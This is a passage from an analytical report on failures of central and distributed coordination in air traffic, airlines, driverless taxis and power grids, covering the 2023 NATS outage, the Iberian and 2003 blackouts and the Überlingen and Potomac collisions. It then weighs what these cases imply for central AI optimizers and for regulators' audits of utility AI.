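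The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If the routers were incompatible, new software may fix them. If the installation was bad, technicians need a rule against forcing a device onto a faulty line. Neither remedy addresses why one device in Arkansas could disturb 17 control centers. A limit on how many connection attempts the network accepts from any one device might have contained the flood in either case.

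### The UK flight-planning failure of August 2023

On August 28, 2023, one of the busiest travel days of the year, a single flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace. An independent panel reconstructed the failure in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross the UK, and the airline had filed it correctly. Eurocontrol converted it to a European format and added more waypoints, the named points that define a route. The UK software then had to pick out the British part of the route for controllers. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and looked for the point where it would leave, checking each candidate against the original plan. The first two candidates were not in that plan, so the software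 rejected them. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, where it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

The software had therefore matched the aircraft's exit from the UK to a place it would pass hours before entering. This was impossible, so the program raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected. Both were down within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

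The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, which would have protected them against a fire or a broken computer. But they ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so in the beta-factor model, the share of failures common to both was effectively 100% for this kind of error. NATS uses different software for the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and aircraft radio, but had judged the extra cost too high for flight-plan processing.

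Restarting the system did not help either, because the message switch that fed it kept each plan at the front of its queue until the system confirmed that it had finished with that plan. Each time engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the same plan and the system shut down again.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop, and staff begin entering plans by hand |
| 11:00 | Flow managers limit UK traffic to 360 flights an hour |
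| 11:47 | An engineer with detailed knowledge of the system reaches the site |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:32 | The store of already processed flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | First call with the software's manufacturer |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

The manufacturer's engineers estimated that they found the solution within about half an hour of joining. The delay came before they joined. The first engineers on duty each covered 50 to 60 systems, the specialist was on call at home because of the holiday, and the staff followed a procedure that brought in more expert help one level at a time. NATS's engineers knew the switch and the flight-plan system well, but the fault depended on how the two interacted.

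Controllers kept aircraft apart as usual during the failure. The system prepares flight data four hours ahead, so controllers could work from stored data at first, though it became less accurate as flights changed speed or route. Staff at seven terminals used the manual fallback mainly to keep the data on airborne flights up to date. They could handle about 60 plans an hour, compared with a typical busy rate of 700 to 800. The panel found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure, but the lost capacity affected over 700,000 passengers and others. Bristol Airport was still dealing with displaced crews and aircraft a week later.

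NATS estimated that expanding the manual fallback to match 80% of the automatic capacity would take about 200 more staff during the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year. The panel put the cost of the outage at £75 million to £100 million. Even if the extra staff prevented all of that cost, they would pay for themselves only if such failures happened more often than once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected that more typing would lead to more dangerous errors. The panel accepted both the cost and the safety arguments against a larger fallback.

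The panel did not accept the design. NATS argued that the program could not distinguish one faulty plan from many, so stopping was the safest response. The panel thought the system should have been able to set aside data that would make it stop. Only one flight would then have lost automatic processing, instead of all of them.

In June 2024, NATS found that the 2018 version of the software contained a check that would have sent the plan to a person and carried on with the rest. The manufacturer left the check out when it rewrote the program in 2021, and NATS had never known about it. The regulator had not audited the rewrite because it seemed unlikely to create a significant safety risk. Nothing that happened in 2023 contradicted that judgment, but in making it the regulator did not consider how much traffic the country would lose in a failure.

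None of the more than 15 million flight plans the system had processed contained this combination of waypoints. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only rates above about one in five million. At roughly three million plans a year, such a plan could still have arrived as often as every 20 months on average.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

The systems in Arkansas and at NATS stopped or became unstable. At Southwest Airlines, the central software kept running but could not keep up.

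A severe winter storm hit much of the United States just before Christmas 2022, including Denver and Chicago, two of Southwest Airlines' largest crew bases. All the big airlines cancelled flights. Most recovered within a few days, but Southwest's cancellations increased after the weather improved. The US Department of Transportation counted 16,900 cancelled Southwest flights and more than two million stranded passengers, and later imposed a $140 million penalty for the airline's treatment of its customers.

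A flight needs an aircraft and a crew in the same place, and the crew must have enough legal working hours left. Southwest used one optimization program to reassign crews across the airline after a disruption. According to the company, the program could solve current and future problems but not past ones. Cancellations came so fast that a flight had often been cancelled or delayed again by the time the program assigned it a crew. The airline no longer had a reliable record of where its crews were, so pilots and flight attendants called to report their locations, and many waited on hold for hours.

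Crew schedulers then tried to do the matching by hand. Andrew Watterson, Southwest's chief operating officer, told employees that the schedulers would make good progress until another disruption undid their work. People can fall behind in this way even when they work faster than new problems arrive. Suppose, as a made-up example, that cancellations break 300 crew assignments an hour and schedulers repair 400. If later cancellations undo 40% of the repairs, only 240 last, and the backlog grows by 60 an hour.

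Southwest broke the cycle by flying only about a third of its schedule for several days while it moved crews and aircraft into position. In the invented example, cutting the schedule might reduce new problems to 100 an hour and the share of repairs that came undone to 10%. With 360 lasting repairs an hour, the backlog would shrink by 260 an hour. The airline returned to a nearly normal schedule on December 30, more than a week after the storm arrived.

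The local operators were mostly ready to work. Crews were waiting in airports, sometimes beside an aircraft that needed them, but could not assign themselves to a flight because only the central office could check their hours and update the schedule. Letting each base assign its own crews might have moved some flights sooner, but it could also have sent crews away from places that needed them more, since Southwest's aircraft and crews travel from city to city instead of returning regularly to a hub.

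The pilots' union told a Senate hearing in 2023 that it had warned for years about the scheduling technology, and that smaller collapses had preceded this one. Southwest stressed the exceptional weather. Both can be right, because a program that copes with ordinary storms can still fail in an exceptional one. But other airlines operated through the same storm, so weather alone does not explain why Southwest took so much longer to recover.

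### Waymo's stalled cars, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped at dark intersections, some long enough to block traffic.

Waymo explained the stalls a few days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and can usually proceed without help, and they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff that it has interpreted the situation correctly. With so many lights out at once, the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road for a reply.

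Each car had its own computer and drove itself, but all the cars relied on the same group of people for help, so the fleet was less distributed than it looked. The group can be small as long as cars need help at different times. For example, 20 people who each take a minute per request can handle 1,200 requests an hour, which is plenty for 1,000 cars that each request help once every two hours. If a power cut makes every car request help six times an hour, the staff receive 6,000 requests, five times what they can handle. The staffing calculation was correct for independent requests, but a power cut makes requests strongly correlated.

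The human confirmations, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, thus created the bottleneck. Waymo suspended the service that evening, directed the cars to pull over and park, and resumed the next day. It also announced a software update that would send cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with more confidence. The update should reduce the number of confirmation requests, but it gives the fleet another shared dependency, because an error in the outage information could mislead every car at once.

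This is the least thoroughly investigated of the four cases, since the explanation comes from the company itself.

### Four kinds of central failure

Failures at a central point can involve a single component, a common cause, a hidden coupling between seemingly separate parts, or a missing fallback, meaning the alternative does not exist or cannot carry enough of the load. Most failures combine several of these, so the table gives the one that did most in each case to turn a local problem into a large one.

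| Case | What the parts shared | Why the backup did not help | Main kind of failure | Central service restored | Effects lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ground stop | A communications network | The flood reached backup lines too | Hidden coupling | Under 5 hours | 3 days |
| UK flight plans | A program and its input | It ran the same program on the same plan | Common cause | 6 hours | About a week |
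| Southwest | A crew-scheduling office and its software | People could not keep up by hand | Missing fallback | More than a week | More than a week |
| Waymo | Remote staff | The cars all needed them at once | Hidden coupling | About a day | About a day |

The classification of some cases is debatable. The ground stop could also count as a common-cause failure, because one flood disturbed both the primary and backup lines. In the UK, a better fallback would have made the common-cause failure much less damaging.

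No case falls under "single component", although a single point of failure is the usual worry about central systems. This is probably because engineers look for components whose failure alone would stop the system, and duplicate them. When one breaks and its backup takes over, passengers notice nothing and nobody commissions a review, so the failures that become famous are the ones that duplication did not prevent.

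In both air traffic cases, engineers had the central system working again within about six hours, but airlines needed days to get aircraft and crews back to where the schedule required them. A shorter outage would therefore not necessarily shorten the disruption in proportion. Six hours of lost processing in about five years of service is an availability of 99.99%, which would be excellent by contract standards.

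### What would carry over to an AI optimizer

Copies of an AI optimizer carry the same danger as other identical backups, and AI could make a failure harder to notice. The UK program stopped when it detected an impossible result, which set off an alarm and brought in the backup. A learned optimizer that misinterpreted one waypoint might produce a plausible plan for the wrong route and keep running, so the backup would not take over.

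A capable AI system might have avoided this error. A person who sees DVL at the end of a route to Paris knows that it means Deauville, and a model that uses context could also identify it correctly. AI would remove some of the brittleness of hand-written rules, but it would not by itself remove the queue that kept sending the same message. Any optimizer needs ordinary software to deliver data and restart it after a fault, and that software can fail in the same ways it does today.

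Just as the 2021 rewrite lost a check, a retrained model can lose an ability that nobody knew the old version had. Running both versions on past traffic is a sensible test, but it would have missed this fault because none of the 15 million plans contained the combination that caused the failure. NATS had told the manufacturer in writing that the software must cope with duplicate waypoints, and a test of that requirement could have exposed the fault. Engineers can also write such tests for an AI optimizer, but only for hazards they have thought of.

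Network failures affect people as well as machines. The November 2026 flood disrupted controllers' radio and radar, and AI played no part in the disruption. But a central optimizer needs data from every center. When 17 of the 22 centers were unstable, a controller at one of the other five could still see and speak to the aircraft in that sector, while a national optimizer would have had to plan with most of its data late or missing. It would need to detect old data and hand decisions back to the centers that still worked.

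The lack of a fallback with enough capacity is the problem that would apply most directly to central AI coordination. Manual entry in the UK could handle only about 8% of the normal load, and people could take over an even smaller share of a network that an optimizer had packed more densely. The UK system's four-hour store of flight data gave staff time to reduce traffic. An optimizer's last plan could do the same if it stayed safe for long enough.

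Southwest's case partly supports using more AI. Its program was the closest of the four systems to a central optimizer, and it failed because it was too slow. Faster software that could start from the current disruption instead of the original schedule might have kept up when both the old program and the schedulers fell behind. It would still have needed the crews' locations, which the airline was collecting by telephone.

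None of the four cases shows what happens when a central AI system gives confident, wrong advice and people follow it. Researchers have studied this on a small scale in the laboratory, but the investigations of these cases cannot show how often it would happen in real operations or how far the damage would spread before anyone noticed.

### How far four cases can be trusted

These cases are well known because they were disasters, so they cannot show how often central systems fail. L3Harris states that it has moved thousands of sites and connections from copper to fiber, largely without interrupting service. Studying only the installation in El Dorado would make such work seem far riskier than it is.

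Near misses are also absent from the record. The failed attempt on October 21 was a warning, and MPR News reports that another router, installed in Texas a few weeks before the ground stop, had also malfunctioned. The public learned of these events only because of what followed. If the technician had given up a second time on November 13, the network would have had the same weakness, but no one would have investigated it. Systems with perfect records may have similar weaknesses.

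Investigators also know the outcome, which makes some warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The UK panel says up to six factors contributed to the failure. Each was harmless on most days, and an engineer who looked at any one of them in July 2023 would have had little reason to expect the shutdown.

Comparing central coordination with distributed judgment would require the number of failures per hour of service, and some measure of their size, for both. Nobody seems to publish these figures. According to MPR News, the ground stop was only the third nationwide one in 25 years. Three events in 25 years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in three years to one in 40, and that range doesn't separate technical failures from other causes. Operators could learn more from smaller events if they recorded every time a backup took over, including when it worked.

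## Investigations of failures among separate decision-makers

Networks can also break down when many people and machines each control a part and nobody sees or controls the whole. Investigators have described this in three large blackouts and two mid-air collisions, none of which involved AI. A central optimizer could have prevented them only if it had the data to detect the problem, enough time to act and the authority to make others comply.

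### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. The voltage rose too high, whereas most large blackouts involve too little power or overloaded lines.

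Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Too much reactive power raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce it. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect when voltage is high.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) sets out the sequence of events. Voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. In the last half hour before the blackout, power twice began swinging back and forth across the grid. The Spanish and French operators calmed the swings, but their measures left some lines more lightly loaded, and voltage rose. Voltage was still within the permitted range when the first power plants disconnected.

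| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Plants producing 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first three losses add up to 2,010 MW in 20 seconds. The plants had also been absorbing reactive power, so when they disconnected, the voltage rose further and caused other plants to disconnect. A shortage of power doesn't explain the collapse, because Continental Europe holds enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW.

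Much of the equipment that could have absorbed the excess reactive power did not respond to voltage. Wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full output absorbed 10 at half output, however high the voltage was. Conventional generators had to absorb the requested amount only 75% of the time, and some apparently failed to do even that. There was no standard for how fast they reacted and no financial penalty for falling short.

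Operators switched the reactors by hand. They had disconnected some during the swings, when voltage was low, and by 12:32 had about 58% of their total capacity connected. They had no time to connect the rest. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before protection systems disconnected generators.

The automatic defense plans in both countries worked as intended, but they were designed for a different emergency. As frequency fell, relays disconnected pumps and then customers. This helps when power is short, but it also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage. Europe's scale for classifying incidents had a similar gap. ENTSO-E's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026) notes that Spain's voltage was more than 10% too high for only 16 seconds. The scale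 counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain had no high-voltage violations by that measure.

Spain had a central grid operator throughout, but it had little control over voltage. A central optimizer could have used the two hours after 10:30 to connect more reactors or start generators able to absorb reactive power. After the first plants disconnected, it would have had 19 seconds before the next group followed, which is enough time for software to act but not for staff to switch reactors by hand.

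The optimizer would also have lacked data. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies, and was still missing some of it months later. The panel could only estimate how many small rooftop solar systems had also disconnected.

Another obstacle was that the law did not allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control at the time, according to a statement from industry associations that Strategic Energy published. Spain changed the rule in June 2025. The associations have an interest in defending renewables, but ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, also blamed voltage control rather than renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

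### How separate units fail together

A generator disconnects at high voltage to protect its own equipment, relying only on its own meter. This endangers the grid when many generators have similar settings and each disconnection raises the voltage for the others.

Suppose each plant that disconnects raises the voltage by 1 kilovolt. Ten plants are set to disconnect at voltages 2 kilovolts apart, starting at 440. If the voltage drifts up to 440, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 441. The next plant, set at 442, stays connected, so the failure stops. Now suppose the settings are only half a kilovolt apart. The first disconnection takes the voltage to 441, which disconnects two more plants. The voltage reaches 443 and disconnects another four, and then the last three follow. The failure spreads if the gap between settings is no larger than the rise each disconnection causes.

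Even if these ten plants had ten owners who had never spoken to each other, the plants' settings would still act as a common cause, so the plants would be much less independent than they appear. The settings don't have to be identical to have this effect. In Spain, many differed from the official requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid.

Spreading out the settings would help, but the plants with the highest ones would have to withstand more voltage, and no owner has much reason to volunteer. It may be better to change how plants respond before they reach the limit. Generators' speed governors also act separately and in much the same way, but they steady the grid because each raises output when frequency falls. Plants that absorb more reactive power as voltage rises would have a similar effect. The effect of identical behavior among local units therefore depends on whether it opposes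 a disturbance or adds to it.

A central grid code or equipment standard usually determines how power plants behave. A mistake in it can therefore affect thousands of separately owned plants, much as a software fault affects every machine that runs the program. An optimizer that dispatched the plants every five minutes would not correct the mistake unless it also changed their settings. ENTSO-E recommends better voltage control by generators and a review of protection settings, and says its remedies are already technically feasible. Most of them do not require a central optimizer.

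### The North American blackout of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The problem developed over an hour, and several organisations each saw part of it. In *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed who knew what.

At 14:14, the alarm software stalled at FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio. Nothing alerted the operators to the failure, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. When the main server failed at 14:41, the stalled program moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working.

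Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency limit. As each line failed, more power shifted onto the remaining lines.

| Organisation | What its staff could see | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Low voltages, and phone calls about trouble | Its own lines failing, since the alarms were silent |
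| AEP, the utility to the south | Its end of a line it shared with FirstEnergy | The loss of another FirstEnergy line nearby |
| MISO, which oversaw reliability for FirstEnergy | Signals from individual switches | Which lines the signals referred to |
| PJM, which oversaw reliability for AEP | An overload on the shared line | The earlier failure that had caused it |

AEP phoned FirstEnergy twice about the shared line, which had briefly disconnected at 14:27. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm, so saw no problem. A nuclear plant also called repeatedly about voltage swings. One FirstEnergy operator concluded that the trouble had to be a local fault or "somebody else's problem". Meanwhile, AEP and PJM began to arrange cuts in long-distance power sales. These cuts would hardly have helped, because the overloaded line was mostly carrying power for local customers.

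The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have prevented the wider blackout. That was 22% of the area's demand, so operators would have needed good evidence before ordering it. The blackout cut off about 61,800 MW. If both outages lasted equally long and cost the same per megawatt, the smaller cut would have been worthwhile once the chance of a collapse exceeded about 2.4% (1,500/61,800).

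At 16:05:57, a fourth high-voltage line disconnected, though it had touched nothing. Its relay divided voltage by current, and a low result normally indicates a short circuit. But an overload can also produce a low result. If voltage falls by 10% and current rises by 50%, the result drops by 40%. Relays applying similar tests disconnected many other lines that had no fault, which spread the blackout faster and farther. Within about seven minutes, 508 generating units had shut down.

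This case favors central coordination more than the Iberian one does. FirstEnergy's computers kept sending accurate data to MISO and AEP after the alarms failed, and there was an hour to act. MISO's authority was weaker because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that gave MISO power over its members, although the task force thought MISO should have issued orders anyway.

However, MISO had central software that was supposed to warn of such problems, and it was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had turned off its automatic runs to fix an error and forgot to turn them back on. After someone noticed, the software still could not produce a solution, because its model showed a failed line in PJM's territory as working. An optimizer that relied on the same model would have lacked an accurate picture of the grid for most of the afternoon, and it would also have needed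 reliable data from outside its own territory.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, rather than to events such as "the alarm processor failed". Even with a central optimizer, someone would still have had to maintain the alarms, trim the trees and test the backup.

### The European split of November 2006

Three years later, separate control rooms in Germany made a similar mistake about a line they shared. On the evening of November 4, 2006, the grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line over the river Ems so a cruise ship could pass safely underneath. It did this about three hours earlier than planned and told its neighbors about the change late. Power shifted to other lines, including one that connected E.ON's grid to its neighbor RWE's.

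E.ON and RWE had different protection settings at their ends of this line, and E.ON's staff did not know that RWE's were lower. To relieve the line, they changed a connection at a substation without first simulating the result. The current rose instead of falling, the line disconnected, and a cascade split the European grid into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power.

Organizations in Ohio had also used different limits for the same line. FirstEnergy gave the fourth line an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076. A shared database and a check before each switching action might have prevented the 2006 mistake without an optimizer. A central system that ran the check automatically would have been more reliable than a phone call, if it had the right settings for both ends.

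Wind farms were another example of local units acting together. Many in western Europe disconnected as frequency fell, which worsened the power shortage. In the northeast, which had a surplus, some reconnected automatically and added to it. Operators still rejoined the three parts of the grid within about 40 minutes.

### The Überlingen collision of July 2002

Two coordinators gave opposite instructions before the collision over Überlingen, Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling both a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet at 36,000 feet, and each aircraft had a collision-avoidance unit. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, gives the timing to the second.

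| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Unit warns of nearby traffic | Unit warns of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | Level flight |
| 21:34:56 | Unit advises a climb as the crew starts to descend | Unit advises a descent, which the crew follows |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | Descending |
| 21:35:19 | Descending | Crew reports its descent to the controller |
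| 21:35:24 | Unit advises a faster climb | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out twice that the unit was advising a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

Either coordinator alone could have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed their units, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the controller's instruction would have put the Tupolev about 1,100 feet below it by the time their paths crossed. The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed its unit.

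The BFU found that the international and national rules on these units were incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright notes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that US rules clearly gave priority to the unit, while International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules did not address the conflict. Two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people had already nearly collided in similar circumstances in January 2001, and escaped only because the pilots saw each other.

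ICAO later gave the onboard collision-avoidance unit explicit priority. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol gives the unit's advisories precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. The response to this coordination failure was thus to rank local machines' advisories above controllers' instructions. The machines can respond faster than a controller, who has to notice the conflict, speak and wait for a crew to react.

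A central optimizer could probably have resolved the conflict much earlier. The aircraft were at the same altitude and under the same controller for nearly five minutes, long enough for fairly simple software to find the problem and move one of them by 1,000 feet. Zurich had conflict-warning software, but maintenance that night had disabled its visual warning. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes how a neighboring center could not get through to Zurich to pass on its own warnings. An optimizer would have helped only if it had kept working during the maintenance.

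Night staffing also left too little spare capacity. The BFU found that the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. An optimizer could have covered for the resting controller, but a manager might equally have used it to justify leaving one controller alone.

An optimizer would also need to detect when an advisory was in force. The Zurich controller repeated the instruction to descend without knowing that the Tupolev's unit had issued a climb advisory, and the Boeing's crew reported their own advisory only 13 seconds before the collision. A system that issues instructions faster than a controller does could cause such conflicts more often, unless it receives advisories automatically and stops instructing the aircraft involved.

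### The Washington collision of January 2025

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. In *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found problems in the tower, both aircraft and the organisations behind them.

One tower controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, which used different radio frequencies, so the two crews could hear the controller but not each other. To make room for departures, the controller asked the jet to land on a different runway, whose approach path ran close to the helicopter route. Because of poor reception, the helicopter crew did not hear about the change.

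When the controller pointed out the jet, it was about 6.5 nautical miles away, among the lights of several other aircraft. The helicopter's instructor pilot said the crew had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller approved. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. At that moment, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind".

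The onboard technology did not make up for this. The jet's unit warned of nearby traffic but could not issue resolution advisories at such a low altitude. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have given an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but pilots did not usually watch them on these routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio. Incorrect settings kept the helicopter from broadcasting its position by the newer system, ADS-B, and the jet had no receiver for the signal. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that with a working transmitter and a receiver, the crews would have had more time to react.

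Most of the Army pilots the NTSB interviewed wrongly assumed that staying at or below the route's published altitude would keep them clear of airliners.

The controller in this airspace was already a central coordinator, with radar data on both aircraft and authority over them, but had passed responsibility for keeping them apart to a crew that could see less. The runway change came more than four minutes before the collision, which could have given software tracking both aircraft enough time to separate them. But an optimizer designed to fit in more flights might also have chosen that runway, unless it had been designed to keep the approach clear of helicopters.

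The NTSB's simulations also support improving onboard equipment. If the jet had carried a newer collision-avoidance unit that gave advisories at lower altitudes, the risk of a collision would have fallen by more than 90%. That figure applies only to this encounter, and lower limits could cause unwanted maneuvers close to the ground. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate the change before requiring it.

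A central view would have been most useful in the years before the accident. FAA position data going back to 2018 showed where airplanes and helicopters came close to each other, and controllers had repeatedly raised concerns. But the FAA, the Army and the airlines did not combine and analyze their data effectively. An AI system could have searched the combined records for dangerous routes without controlling any aircraft.

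Somebody would still have had to act on the result. The FAA had the authority to move the helicopter route but had not acted on earlier recommendations to reduce the risk. It removed the relevant section of the route from its charts six weeks after the collision.

### Restarting a dead grid

After a blackout, local operators have to rebuild the network from small pieces. Most power plants need electricity for pumps and controls before they can generate any. A few, often hydroelectric, can start without outside power, a process engineers call a black start. Operators use such a plant to energize nearby lines, connect some customers and start other plants. This creates an island, a small grid that runs by itself until operators can join it to another.

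Small grids are hard to keep steady. On a European grid with typical governor settings, a change in load equal to the grid's full generating capacity would change the frequency by about 2.5 hertz. If an island has 100 MW of capacity, connecting a 10 MW district lowers its frequency by 0.25 hertz. On a 30,000 MW grid, the same district would lower it by less than a thousandth of a hertz. After hours without power, refrigerators and heaters start together, so the district may draw much more than its normal 10 MW. An operator who knows the area can connect a smaller part first.

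After the Iberian blackout, operators in Spain used black-start plants and imported power from France and Morocco. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. The restart needed central coordination too, because connecting two islands (separately powered sections of the grid) can damage equipment if their frequencies or voltages differ.

Some parts of a grid that separate during a cascade keep running without any operator's help. In 2003, most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces stayed connected to each other after separating from the rest of the grid, and their generation and demand came back into balance. Part of western New York also kept its power, with support from hydroelectric plants and a connection to Quebec. Each area had enough generation nearby to run alone. A plan that moves all production to the cheapest distant plants could remove that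 local supply.

An optimizer could help plan the order for reconnecting plants and customers, and update the plan as attempts fail. But it would need electricity and working communications during the blackout, and data from substations that may have neither. Local crews may have to start plants and report readings by telephone or radio. Few will have done this in a real emergency, so they depend on practice. Digital Substation reports a recommendation to test black-start plants every three years, and again after any major change to their voltage regulators or protection systems.

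## Audits and rules on who may overrule a central system

In the hour before the 2003 blackout, MISO was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator but had no clear power to give it orders. A central optimizer raises the same problem, and rules have to settle who must follow its instructions and who may refuse them. Regulators settled much of this for human coordinators long ago, but some have only begun to ask what AI utilities use.

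### The New York inquiry

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, began an inquiry into how gas, water and electric companies use AI. The inquiry is closer to the first step of an audit, though the headline of Walton (2026), *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls it an audit. No findings are public yet.

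According to Utility Dive, the commission ordered each company to file a complete inventory of its AI uses, along with its policies and procedures for them. The commission will compare these with commonly accepted governance frameworks. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), companies must also state what kind of model each system uses, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, and report twice a year. The first filings were due within 60 days, by mid-November.

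The regulators wrote that the extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear". They worry about risks including hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". They know that utilities use AI to predict outages, find trees near power lines in drone images and look for spare grid capacity for large new customers. None of these systems dispatches power plants or switches lines, so the dependency in the headline is mostly on AI for supporting work.

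An inventory shows where a company uses AI, but not whether its staff could overrule the AI or manage without it. To judge that, the commission would need to know how often staff reject a recommendation, how long they have to decide, and how well service runs with the system off. A utility that turned off its outage predictions for a week and restored power as fast as usual would not depend on them much.

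Mandatory reports are useful because companies don't always volunteer the details. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, announced in September that it would use AI agents to carry out multi-step processes autonomously. Its chief financial officer said accountability and risk management would stay with people, but the utility declined to tell Utility Dive which processes it would automate.

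Arizona's regulator opened its own inquiry on March 24. Its starting point is more optimistic, since the inquiry's title refers to using AI to deliver energy and water "more efficiently and reliably", according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026). EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* argues that the practical issue is what a utility can show about how its system actually behaves, how it logs that behavior, and who is accountable for failures. No federal rulebook covers AI in utility operations, and EEPower expects other states to copy whichever framework comes first.

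### Reconstructing a decision

Judging whether an operator was right to accept or reject a plan requires a record of the information the system had and what it recommended. The expert who told Wilden that most utilities could not produce such a record was talking about AI in general, but the difficulty depends on the software. A conventional dispatch program normally gives the same plan each time it gets the same inputs and settings, so an investigator can run it again. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) explains that developers usually build some randomness into language models. A second run may therefore give a different answer. Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote the guidance.

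A utility that uses such a model therefore has to save each output when the model produces it, and record the model's version and what the operator did next. It also has to save the input data exactly as the model received them, because staff may later correct a faulty meter reading.

A system's omissions are harder to audit than its actions. An article in Utility Dive gives the example of an AI tool that reduces the 10,000 events a security system flags each day to 500 alerts. Auditors may ask why the tool dismissed the other 9,500, and most utilities could not answer. If one of those events was a real intrusion, an auditor who checked 100 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

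An opinion piece on Energy Central concludes that nobody can ever definitively audit a large language model or fix a fault in it, so an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the main power grid. This is a fair objection to trusting a model's own account of its reasons, but it is weaker against a design in which something else checks every action. An engineer can test a proposed switching action with a power-flow calculation without knowing how the model came up with it. Regulators certify human operators in much the same way, by testing what they do. But such a check only covers what it calculates, so it would detect an overloaded line but not a plan that slowly uses up the reserves needed for the evening.

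### The EU's human-oversight duty

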